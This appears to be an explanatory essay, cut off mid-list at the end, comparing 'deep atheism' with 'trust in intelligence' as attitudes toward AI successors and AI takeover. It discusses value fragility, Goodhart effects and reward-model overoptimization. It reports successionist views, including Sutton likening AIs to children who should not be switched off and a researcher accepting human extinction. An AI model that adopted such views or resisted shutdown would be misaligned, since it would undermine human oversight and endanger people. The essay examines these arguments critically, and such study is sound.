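# Deep atheism and trust in intelligence: two attitudes toward AI successors

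## What it means to value a future run by AI

Many people who study advanced AI worry that AI systems will one day take control of the world from humans. They usually argue about how likely this is and how to prevent it. A different question is how bad a takeover would be in the long run. Suppose AI systems with goals nobody intended took control and built a civilization that lasted for millions of years. That future could be immeasurably worse than one in which humans had stayed in charge, somewhat worse, or even no worse. The answer affects how much people should be willing to give up to prevent a takeover, for instance by slowing AI down and waiting longer for any medicines it would bring.

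If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to build, enjoy or suffer anything. To call that a long-run disaster, one only has to think that a decent civilization is better than none. An AI takeover is different, as the philosopher William MacAskill explains in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The AI systems would probably go on building and expanding after they had pushed humans aside or killed them. So anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long run has to think that the AI civilization would be worse than the human one.

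The comparison leaves out the people alive at the time. If a takeover killed them, it would be a catastrophe for them whatever came afterwards, and people can object to that without a theory of the far future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise said in a 2024 lecture at Stanford that many philosophical views, including religious ones, give people reason not to want AI to kill them.

The asteroid case also contrasts cleanly with AI takeover only if no other civilization ever replaces humanity. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would eventually develop intelligence and rebuild civilization. If that didn't happen, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that the region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Someone who expects the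 replacements to be about as good as humanity should then value preventing extinction only a quarter as much as they would if nothing could replace us. This matches the 75% reduction that Forethought's essay gives as an illustration.

### Successors, takeovers and moral patients

An AI successor is an AI system, or a civilization of them, that replaces humans in the main role of shaping the future. This could happen peacefully. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought publication, allows for both voluntary and involuntary handovers. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the future without human consent. Humans might survive a takeover. In one of the article's examples, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) produces a future of almost no value but keeps some *Homo sapiens* around, much as people conserve giant pandas.

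Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, but those goals need not be bad. If a tobacco company tried to build an AI devoted to selling cigarettes and ended up with one devoted to public health, that AI would be misaligned. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with him. In practice, most people who use the word "misaligned" have worse goals than public health in mind.

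A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake. Most people would count a dog as one, but not a thermostat. Whether an AI system is a moral patient depends partly on facts about AI and partly on moral theory, as Matthew Barnett explains in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Hedonistic utilitarians, who think only pleasure and suffering matter, will ask whether the system is conscious. Preference utilitarians, who care about beings getting what they want, may need to know only whether it has preferences. Moral patients can still be dangerous. Carlsmith compares AIs to the grizzly bears that the activist Timothy Treadwell approached with great gentleness, one of which eventually ate him.

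### Where the value could come from

A future run by AI could be valuable because the AIs' own lives go well, because the AIs pursue good ends, or because what they do produces good things as a by-product. People often conflate these reasons, but any one of them can hold without the others.

A future run by AI could have value because of the AIs' own lives. The stock example of an AI with a pointless goal is a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, usually imagined as feeling nothing. Barnett asks readers to imagine a civilization of paperclip makers that are conscious and take satisfaction in the work. He compares them with a human who wants a luxury wristwatch. The desire for the watch does not seem to him much worthier than the desire for a paperclip, but in both cases somebody gets what they wanted and may feel good about it. On a theory that values satisfaction wherever it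 occurs, both outcomes have value.

Whether an AI has good ends is separate from whether it has experiences. An AI with no experiences could devote itself to filling planets with flourishing creatures, and the result would be very good even though the AI's own life contributed nothing. Barnett thinks misaligned AIs might have aims that are at least partly good. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so the systems learn human concepts of what is worth having, and he expects those concepts to influence what the systems come to want. He grants that an AI could learn the concepts without acquiring the preferences.

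The remaining possibility is that conscious beings would exist as by-products. A civilization with large projects needs workers, and for some jobs the most efficient worker might be conscious. Conscious beings would then exist in great numbers, though nobody created them for their own sake. Barnett argues that much the same would be true under human control, because he expects people to spend most of their resources on their own consumption.

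By-products can also be terrible. Humans already breed tens of billions of animals for meat. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) takes seriously the possibility that the resulting misery outweighs most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. An AI civilization indifferent to its workers could cause similar misery on a larger scale.

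Someone who judges a misaligned AI future worthless must therefore believe that none of these things matters, or that the good and the bad happen to cancel out. Showing that the AIs would have silly goals isn't enough.

### A scale, and something to compare with

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a scale that makes judgments like "worthless" and "somewhat worse" more exact. Extinction with no morally valuable successor, effectively an empty universe, has a value of 0. The best achievable future has a value of 1, and they define it as the future humanity would reach at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

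We can value every other future F by comparing it with a gamble that gives the best achievable future with probability *p* and an empty universe otherwise. We adjust *p* until the gamble is exactly as good as having F for certain. The gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so F is worth *p* too. For example, if a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of an empty universe seems exactly as good as a guarantee of F, then F is worth 0.3.

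Some futures would be worse than an empty universe, for example because they held vast suffering and little good to offset it. Their values are negative and can be lower than −1, and we can use a gamble to determine them too. Suppose that an 80% chance of some dreadful future and a 20% chance of the best one are together exactly as good as the certainty of an empty universe. Then the dreadful future is worth −0.25, because 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.

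A person should score a future above 0.5 only if they prefer it to a coin flip between the best achievable future and extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, with war over and nature restored. Many people would prefer this utopia to the coin flip. But someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives might take the coin flip, since a galaxy full of such lives could be worth billions of times more than a single solar system of them. A person's score therefore depends heavily on their moral view, and a future that is lovely by any ordinary standard can score very low. Some moral views cannot rank every pair of outcomes, so they yield no scores.

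People commonly place AI takeover at roughly 0, alongside extinction, as MacAskill himself does when he separates the problem of surviving from the problem of flourishing. That placement depends on what the AIs would be like and what they would do, because the scale's definition does not by itself put an AI civilization with a morally valuable life of its own at 0.

The other half of the comparison is the human benchmark, the expected value of the future if humans keep control. The loss from a takeover is the human benchmark minus the value of the AI-run future. Suppose the AI-run future is worth 0.05. If the human benchmark is 0.9, the loss is 0.85. If the benchmark is only 0.1, the loss is 0.05, one seventeenth as much, even though the AIs are the same. If the benchmark is 0.03, the takeover improves the long-run future, leaving aside the harm to anyone it killed.

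MacAskill expects that, if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best achievable one. This is a lower benchmark for a human-run future than people tend to tacitly assume. One of his reasons is that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors, so that one serious failure ruins the whole. He and Moorhouse give a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. An outcome at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48, so the average future is only around 7% as good as a very lucky one. The exact figure means little because the choice of five factors is arbitrary, but the model shows how a civilization could do middling-to-well on most things and still lose nearly all the value it could have achieved.

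"Humans keep control" also covers control by very different kinds of people. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an immortal dictator who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it so that he won't change his mind. A future under this dictator counts toward the human benchmark, as does a free and thoughtful one. For similar reasons, Forethought's earlier essay questions whether anyone can consistently claim to know that AI civilization would be worse than human civilization while refusing to say whether, for instance, American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future.

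### Moral facts and clever minds

For any score on this scale, we can ask whose standards produced it. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. A realist can compare morality to mathematics. Aliens who had never heard of humans would still discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and on this view they could also discover that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

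Antirealism denies that there are moral truths of this kind. Carlsmith illustrates it with an agent that cares only about paperclips and reflects on its values. However well it reflects, it will ask questions like whether an oddly bent piece of metal counts as a paperclip. A person who started out caring about people would end up with different values, and the antirealist holds that no fact independent of them both makes either of them right.

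The scale works under both realism and antirealism. MacAskill suggests that an antirealist can replace the realist's correct moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 26% accepted or leaned toward antirealism.

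Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, though it is easy to confuse with antirealism. Bostrom (2012) gave the standard version in *The Superintelligent Will*, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Carlsmith's example is a chess engine, which will keep playing chess however good it gets, and will not at some point decide that it ought to be helping the meek. A person can accept orthogonality and still think that the minds developers actually build will mostly turn out decent.

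A moral realist can also accept it. According to Dung, a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers, without caring about any of it.

### Two attitudes

Carlsmith's January 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk* gave the name "deep atheism" to an attitude that goes beyond disbelief in God to distrust of nature and of bare intelligence. Bare intelligence here means the ability to reason and reach goals, whatever those goals are. Someone with this attitude expects little good from an AI successor unless human values shaped its goals.

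Trust in intelligence is the default expectation that minds become morally better as they become more intelligent. The phrase is a label for a family of views, and the people who hold them do not use it. Someone with this attitude regards AI successors, including misaligned ones, more favorably.

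## Deep atheism: distrust of nature and of bare intelligence

Most atheists reject the all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God of monotheism. Carlsmith calls this shallow atheism. A shallow atheist may still count on something else to make things turn out well, such as nature, scientific progress, an old tradition or the competence of whoever is in charge. A deep atheist is as unwilling to rely on these as on God.

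Carlsmith's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose writing shaped much of the debate about AI risk. Yudkowsky points to grim facts about nature. Parasitic wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Old elephants starve when they lose their last set of teeth. He also mocks biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding and so conserve their prey. Yudkowsky says that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations, the adults began eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper Yudkowsky cites and couldn't find this result. In its data, adults from the small-population groups ate eggs and larvae less often than the control beetles did. Carlsmith acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have meant another paper.

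The distrust extends to people and institutions. Yudkowsky has written about losing faith in his parents' judgment, and he warns readers against relying on teachers, on "Science" as a tradition, and even on the community of rationalists that grew up around his own essays. He points to the failures of drug regulators, of housing policy, and of governments during the Covid pandemic.

Intelligence might look like an exception, since Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to be able to do almost anything. But he accepts orthogonality. Intelligence can help a mind work out what its own values imply, but the values have to come from somewhere else. (Some moral realists disagree, because they think a mind can find out by reasoning what is good.)

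Deep atheists of this kind still trust the human heart, by which Carlsmith means the things people care about, such as love, friendship and pleasure. Evolution has no aims, yet it left people with these attachments. For an antirealist, it is no lucky coincidence that the attachments lead people to value good things, because on that view people judge what is good by those same attachments. Intelligence is then enormously useful for pursuing what people care about. Yudkowsky also considers himself on humanity's side and sees human values as the key to a good future, though how far one person should trust another's heart is a further question.

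### The argument from priors

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it. Carlsmith suggests that much of Yudkowsky's pessimism grows out of an argument about priors, which runs roughly like this:

1. No good mind made the world.
2. So the fact that something exists gives no reason to think it good.
3. To be good, a thing has to be arranged in some specific way, and most arrangements fall outside it.
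4. So a process that nobody steers toward the good will probably miss it.

Someone who believes that a perfectly good creator is behind everything can reject this from the start. They can trust that even a forest fire somehow fits into a good plan, without seeing how, but an atheist has no such guarantee.

A process that nobody steers is more likely to produce something of no value, good or bad, than something actively bad, because a bad thing, like a good one, has to be arranged in a specific way. The argument therefore doesn't conclude that the world is probably bad. For the same reason, deep atheists usually picture the future under a misaligned AI as a wasted universe rather than a hell, although an indifferent process can still kill everyone in its way.

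The argument depends mostly on the claim that goodness is specific, which Carlsmith admits he can't make precise. In his example, a murder has a million possible suspects, and a detective who accuses one of them without further evidence is almost certainly wrong. Yet "this man didn't do it" is also a hypothesis about the murder, and it is almost certainly right. Claims that things are a *particular* way are mostly false, but nobody has a good general test for which claims count as particular.

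Whether goodness is specific also depends on one's ethics. Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand and guessing, before looking inside, whether the result is good. The guess should be no if only a sandcastle counts as good, and yes if anything except a sandcastle does. Suppose the sand has ten features, each settled by a coin flip. The chance of a good result is 1 in 1,024 if only ten heads counts as good, and 1,023 in 1,024 if every outcome except ten heads does.

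Some people do hold an ethics of the second kind. Suffering-focused ethics gives priority to preventing suffering, and most possible arrangements of matter don't suffer, so someone who holds it and knows nothing yet about the world should expect things to be fine. Carlsmith observes that suffering-focused ethics is in this sense the optimistic one, despite its gloomy reputation. Its strictest followers would not object to a universe of paperclips if nobody suffered in making them. They couldn't use MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, because they don't consider any future better than an empty one.

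Evidence also overrides priors quickly. Most people aren't named Joe, but we know that Carlsmith is. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but the streets are full of them. Someone with a suffering-focused ethics would lose any optimism based on priors after looking at a hospital or a slaughterhouse. Similarly, developers train AI on purpose, so even a badly trained system's goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. The argument from priors gives a starting point, and what people know about a system's training should move them away from it, perhaps a long way.

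### Following evidence is not the same as distrust

Yudkowsky's kind of deep atheism combines a rule for forming beliefs with a set of conclusions about the world, and Carlsmith wants to keep the two separate. The rule is to follow the evidence and not treat a claim as more likely because it is comforting. Anyone who accepts this rule must admit that reality could be as horrible as the evidence allows. Even a believer who is 99% sure that God is good has to leave some small chance that God is cruel.

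But people who follow the rule can admit that something *could* be terrible and still trust it, and they often do when the evidence supports it. Carlsmith imagines someone who looks carefully at parents, civilization and nature and ends up 99.3% confident that all will be well. He thinks that person would be wrong about our world, given the disease and death in it, but would not have broken any rule of reasoning.

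Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky mixes the two, and often treats people who disagree with his verdicts as though they had broken the rule. Yudkowsky has written that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until their core trust in the sanity of the people around them has broken. But people have to find out how sane those around them are, and the answer will vary from family to family.

Carlsmith, following the writer Kaj Sotala, also points out that constant vigilance takes time and effort, which the mere possibility of danger can't justify. If a parent says that a bridge is safe, a child gains something by rechecking it only if the child is likely to judge its safety better than the parent. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky most convincing on death, and less so on the competence of institutions.

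The same mix-up can occur in arguments about AI successors. Calling someone naive for expecting an AI trained on human writing to turn out fairly decent doesn't show whether that person is thinking wishfully or has looked at the same facts as a pessimist and weighed them differently.

### Why indifference would leave almost nothing

A deep atheist who thinks AI may not share our values needs a further claim to conclude that an AI-run future is worth about 0. Yudkowsky set out this claim, the fragility of value, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), writing that a future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth".

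In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, across every galaxy it can reach. Yudkowsky thinks this future would be worth next to nothing, even though each moment in it is wonderful.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind doesn't need a taste for novelty, because although learning requires trying new things, it requires only a limited amount of exploration. A diner who wants the best possible dinner every night will try restaurants until further search stops being worthwhile, and then eat at the best one forever. Only a diner who minds repetition will keep trying new places. Evolution happened to give humans a dislike of repetition for its own sake, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for most other minds to have it.

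Yudkowsky gives two more cases. An AI might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not care whether anyone really discovers anything or helps anyone, and so fill the future with pleasant illusions. Or it might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoys them. He says there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but he doesn't say this of every value.

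These cases are less clear-cut than Yudkowsky suggests. A hedonist would rate endless repeated bliss very highly. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, says he is no fan of a universe of pleasant illusions but would still strongly prefer it to paperclips, which would put it well above 0 on a scale where paperclips score about 0. The unconscious civilization is Yudkowsky's strongest case, since more moral views agree that a universe with no conscious beings has little value.

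*Value is Fragile* also takes up an objection from self-described cosmopolitans, that a galaxy of strange beings absorbed in strange projects could be as good as one full of people like us. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, and that this is what the future looks like if things go *right*. But delight in strange minds is itself a human value, one that not all humans share, and a machine whose only goal is paperclips has no reason to create interesting aliens.

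This rests on the general principle that valuable things come about because someone who values them works to produce them. The principle is false as a universal rule, since in Yudkowsky's own account evolution, which has no values, produced creatures who love their children. He calls this a moral miracle and doesn't expect it to happen again. The conscious workers that an AI civilization might create as by-products would be another exception if their lives went well.

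### What extreme optimization does to a proxy

The examples of boredom and illusion suggest a pattern but don't prove one. Carlsmith has found nothing closer to a formal argument than a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A school that pays teachers by test results may get higher scores and less learning. The test score is a proxy, something people pursue in place of the real goal because the two usually go together.

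*Embedded Agency* (2019) defines *extremal* Goodhart as a failure in which the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but stops tracking it in the unusual cases that hard optimization reaches. Weak optimization may show no sign of the problem.

A toy version of the boredom example shows how this happens. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources. It puts *x* units into making experiences intense and *y* units into making them varied, and the value of the result is √(*x* × *y*). An AI that cares only about intensity takes over when *x* is 10 and *y* is 90, so the value is 30, and starts shifting resources to intensity. At 30 and 70 the value has risen to about 46, and at 50 and 50 it reaches its maximum of 50. Up to this point, anyone watching would think that the AI shared their values. But the AI keeps shifting resources, and the value falls back to 30 at 90 and 10, then to 0 when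 all 100 units go to intensity.

Something similar happens in real AI systems. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train another AI to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers were better. It keeps rewarding length even after longer answers stop being better. In the paper's experiments, optimizing answers for a reward model's score first improved them, as judged by a separate, trusted scorer, but further optimization made them worse. This harmful effect shrank smoothly as the reward models got larger, which suggests that better proxies can withstand more optimization.

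Carlsmith's most general version of the worry about the far future is that extreme optimization searches an immense space of possible futures, where the connection between the AI's values and ours might break down. If it does, the AI's preference for a future is no evidence of how good that future is for us. We should expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about 0 to most people. He doesn't consider the argument airtight, since somebody would still have to explain when and why the connection breaks.

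Mathematical work on Goodhart's law gives part of the answer. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They model optimization as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. If, first, G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, their formula puts the expected value of G at about 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, times the threshold. With a threshold of 10, G averages roughly 8. Some of the high proxy score comes from error, but optimizing harder still raises the average value of the true goal.

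Errors with a heavy tail are more dangerous. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve, as with people's wealth but not their height. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. If the error is also unrelated to the goal, the expected value of the goal falls back to its ordinary average no matter how hard anyone optimizes, as Carlsmith's argument predicts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "weak" Goodhart for cases where further optimization becomes useless and "strong" Goodhart for cases where it does harm.

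Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. In one version, the goal averages 1 before any optimization. With a threshold of 20 it averages about 1/20², or 0.0025, and with a threshold of 100, about 0.0001. The example proves that optimization can wipe out nearly everything of value, but it doesn't show that this would usually happen, because they built the link between error and goal into it. Which kind of error an AI's values would contain is an empirical question, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

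### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual errors, since each removes one component of human values completely. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than it does now that AI systems learn from vast numbers of examples.

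The toy civilization shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose the AI now cares about both intensity and variety but gives them the wrong weights. It maximizes *x*^(1−*w*) × *y*^*w*, where *w* is the weight on variety, so it spends 100 × *w* units on variety. With the correct weights of 0.5 each, it would spend 50 units on intensity and 50 on variety.

| AI's weight on variety | Units spent on variety | Value, as a share of the best possible |
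|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 50 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

An AI that undervalues variety by a fifth loses only 2% of the value, even though it optimizes as hard as it can. It loses all of it only if it leaves variety out. Carlsmith quotes a stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that if someone had an exact, 1000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value that an AI produced by following it would fall off rapidly. That may be true of random changes to a computer file, where one altered character can turn a program into nonsense, but training on examples tends to produce different errors. Grace says she can't describe any slight change to human values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether a slightly different concept of justice is supposed to be one.

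Still, the table depends on the assumption that the AI's mistake has a simple form and is the same everywhere. A defender of fragility can answer that an AI's values might match ours closely in familiar situations and diverge wildly in strange ones. Image generators produce *typical* faces, and *Embedded Agency* points out that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. An AI redesigning a galaxy would be looking for the highest-scoring future, which might not be typical.

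Small errors would do little damage if they stayed small everywhere. Suppose an AI scores every possible future within 0.05 of its correct value and picks the one with the highest score. At worst, it overrates the future it picks by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best. For the future to become nearly worthless, the AI has to be badly wrong about something, probably a kind of future unlike anything in its training. So the dispute between Grace and Yudkowsky is largely about how well the values an AI learns carry over to situations nobody has ever seen.

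It also depends on how hard AI systems will optimize. Grace thinks many useful systems could work toward a result without seizing every possible means to it. A system could tidy a house without trying to make it as tidy as possible. If hard optimizers do damage whenever their goals are slightly off, customers have a reason to prefer milder ones. She acknowledges that this reason weakens when the damage falls on someone else.

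### Grief and optimistic cosmism

These arguments may not be why people become deep atheists. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, treats the attitude mainly as something that happens to people. He says that parents who lose a child to cancer may come to feel that they live in a much harsher universe, even though they don't revise their estimate of child mortality. He thinks everyone already has some stance of this kind, formed by temperament, culture, habit, emotion and considered beliefs, and that the beliefs are often the least important of these.

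Yudkowsky's life fits this account. His brother Yehuda died at nineteen, and in an essay Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, which Carlsmith quotes at length, he was furious at a world that permits such things. His religious family had to understand the death as the act of a loving God, but Yudkowsky wrote that he had never felt a moment of disbelief, because he already knew what kind of universe he lived in.

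Nielsen has reservations about the term "deep atheism." When he mentions it, people tell him that the idea is about the character of the universe and has little to do with atheism. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer, wondered after his wife's death whether God might be evil. Nielsen thinks Lewis was a deep atheist for a while, though he never stopped believing in God. Einstein was something close to an atheist, but he was so confident in the order of the universe that Nielsen wouldn't call him a deep atheist.

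Nielsen calls his own position "optimistic cosmism". He accepts that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile, and is impressed that people can still make parts of it friendly. Nothing obvious guaranteed this, since we can imagine universes too chaotic for anyone inside them to understand or control. In ours, simple theories explain a great deal, mathematics works, and self-repairing creatures can evolve and build courts and hospitals. Several billion people can now expect to eat enough, learn to read and live past seventy. He concedes a selection effect, since nobody could wonder about the matter in a universe too hostile for thinking beings.

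Optimistic cosmism disagrees with deep atheism less than its name suggests. Nielsen is impressed by what the universe *allows* capable creatures to do, whereas deep atheists make a claim about what happens when nobody with good values is in control. The same universe that allows humans to build hospitals would also allow an AI to build paperclip factories. His optimism is relevant to AI successors only if there is some further reason to think they would want hospitals, or something as good. He says that the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism. He is also troubled by Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly the idea that many civilizations will sooner or later discover a technology that destroys them. If the hypothesis is true, the friendly places that people build won't last.

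The fact that grief helps to produce deep atheism does not by itself count against it. A belief can have an emotional cause and still be true, and optimism has emotional causes too. Yudkowsky suspects that most hopeful views of the universe begin in wishful thinking, and Carlsmith points out that this is itself an empirical claim. Bereavement can even provide evidence for deep atheism if the person had believed that a kind providence protected their family.

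The origin of a person's view matters more when their confidence exceeds their evidence. One death, however terrible, is weak evidence about whether governments are competent, and no evidence about whether an AI trained on human writing will care about people. If a person's distrust spread to these subjects after a loss, they have reason to re-examine their view of each one. An optimist who has led a safe and comfortable life has the same reason, though the math behind Goodhart's law doesn't depend on either person's history.

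## Trust in intelligence, and the views it is confused with

Someone who trusts intelligence expects minds to become morally better as they become more intelligent. "Better" refers to what a mind cares about and does, so moral knowledge alone isn't enough. Dung imagines a superintelligence that writes excellent ethics papers but doesn't care about ethics. It would be no better in this sense than a less intelligent machine that cared just as little.

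The expectation is that the chance of decent values rises with intelligence, which doesn't require that chance to be high. Suppose an analyst gives an AI of roughly human intelligence a 10% chance of having decent values, and a far more intelligent AI trained in the same way a 30% chance. That analyst trusts intelligence but still expects most superintelligent AIs to turn out badly. The condition about training matters because developers might take more care over the characters of their most capable systems. If those systems behaved best, the training would explain it, and a deep atheist could agree.

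Trust in intelligence is also a default expectation, held before learning anything about a particular mind. One brilliant murderer doesn't refute it, just as one smoker who lives to ninety-five doesn't refute the link between smoking and early death. Evidence against it would be a pattern in which minds gain intelligence, nothing else about them changes, and they behave no better. Some people define whatever a superintelligence does as good, which protects the view from such evidence but means they are no longer predicting how minds behave.

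Yudkowsky once held this view himself. In 2008 he recalled that in 1997 he had expected any superintelligence to do the right thing automatically, and to understand what that was better than people could.

### Four reasons to welcome a successor

Trust in intelligence is easy to confuse with successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading intelligence. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invite-only symposium on successionism at the New York Academy of Sciences. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did the journalist Sigal Samuel, who described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was "probably the only room in the country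 where most people disagree with you".

The guests had different reasons for disagreeing with Carson. A biologist told Samuel afterwards that humans should merge with AI and then let it control its own evolution, though he thought only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

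One gathering of invited guests can't show how common such opinions are. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold these opinions but that those few have great influence. The same article recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Calling digital life natural is a different claim from calling it desirable, and neither claim implies that digital minds would behave well.

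At least four views can lead a person to welcome an AI successor:

1. Intelligence leads minds to the good.
2. Intelligence, or complexity, is itself what is good.
3. AIs are our descendants, and deserve the tolerance we give our children.
4. AI will replace us whatever we do, so we should accept it.

Of the four views, only the claim that intelligence leads minds to the good is trust in intelligence. A person can hold any one of the four without the others, and they need different evidence. Some people who want something to replace our species also don't want it to be a separate AI. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Torres (2026) complains that the word "successionism" hides a large group who reject AI successors but hope that posthumans will take over from *Homo sapiens*. These posthumans would be transformed versions of people living now, such as people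 who had uploaded their minds to computers.

### When intelligence is itself the goal

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Vox reports that he has called it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. His argument is about physics and doesn't claim that the resulting minds would be kind, so it differs from trust in intelligence even though it sounds similar. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), reproduces part of it. Verdon writes that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. He concludes that the universe favors futures in which matter gets better at this, and that e/acc should help it along.

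Elon Musk wrote something similar in an October 2026 post, reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). He called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Musk doesn't indicate in the post what the superintelligence should do when it reaches the stars.

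The claim that intelligence or complexity is what matters is a claim about value, so no experiment could refute it and Verdon's physics couldn't establish it. Gravity makes things fall, but nobody thinks this makes falling good. The way to test such a claim is to look for cases where the proposed measure gives a high score to something nobody wants.

Complexity fails this test on its standard mathematical definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A good compression program can shrink a million characters of ordinary English to about a quarter of their size, because the text contains many patterns. Pure noise of the same length has no patterns, so no program much shorter than the noise can reproduce it. The noise is therefore at least four times as complex as the English. Entropy also fails the test, because it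 is highest when matter and energy have spread out into a thin, even gas.

A defender can answer that they mean a richer kind of complexity, or a sense of intelligence that no formula captures yet. That may be so, but they should still say whether they would accept slightly more of that quality if it came with vastly more misery, because anyone who would refuse also cares about something else.

### When AIs count as children

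Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025. Later that year he told a *Wall Street Journal* writer that AIs are analogous to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts the interview. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier called future machines our progeny, or "mind children".

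In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that we can regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and feel horrified. He said this feels to him like a choice. If it is, no discovery about AI could show that he chose wrongly, but for the same reason, we can't infer what AIs will do from a choice to call them family.

The claim that AIs deserve a parent's *tolerance* is easier to test. Parents can usually let their children go their own way safely because children have human brains, grow up among other people, and share most of their parents' basic wants. If AIs turned out to have nothing comparable, the analogy would give us no reason to be as lenient with them. Evidence that AIs had learned similar wants from human writing would support the claim.

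Patel also objected that kinship doesn't make people safe. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. (The economist Robin Hanson also compares AIs with future humans, but uses the comparison to question our fear of AI.) Patel suggested that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to give them robust values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton replied by asking whether there are any values that everyone can agree on.

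That doubt is odd for someone who trusts intelligence, because it leaves unclear what more intelligent minds would be getting better at. Sutton's optimism seems to come instead from the low standard he thinks humans have set. He told Patel that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and that this makes him open to change.

Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, which would rule out a takeover by definition. This is hard to reconcile with his answer when the *Journal*'s writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. He began by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

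### When replacement looks inevitable

Sutton's best-known argument is about what will happen. He gave it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
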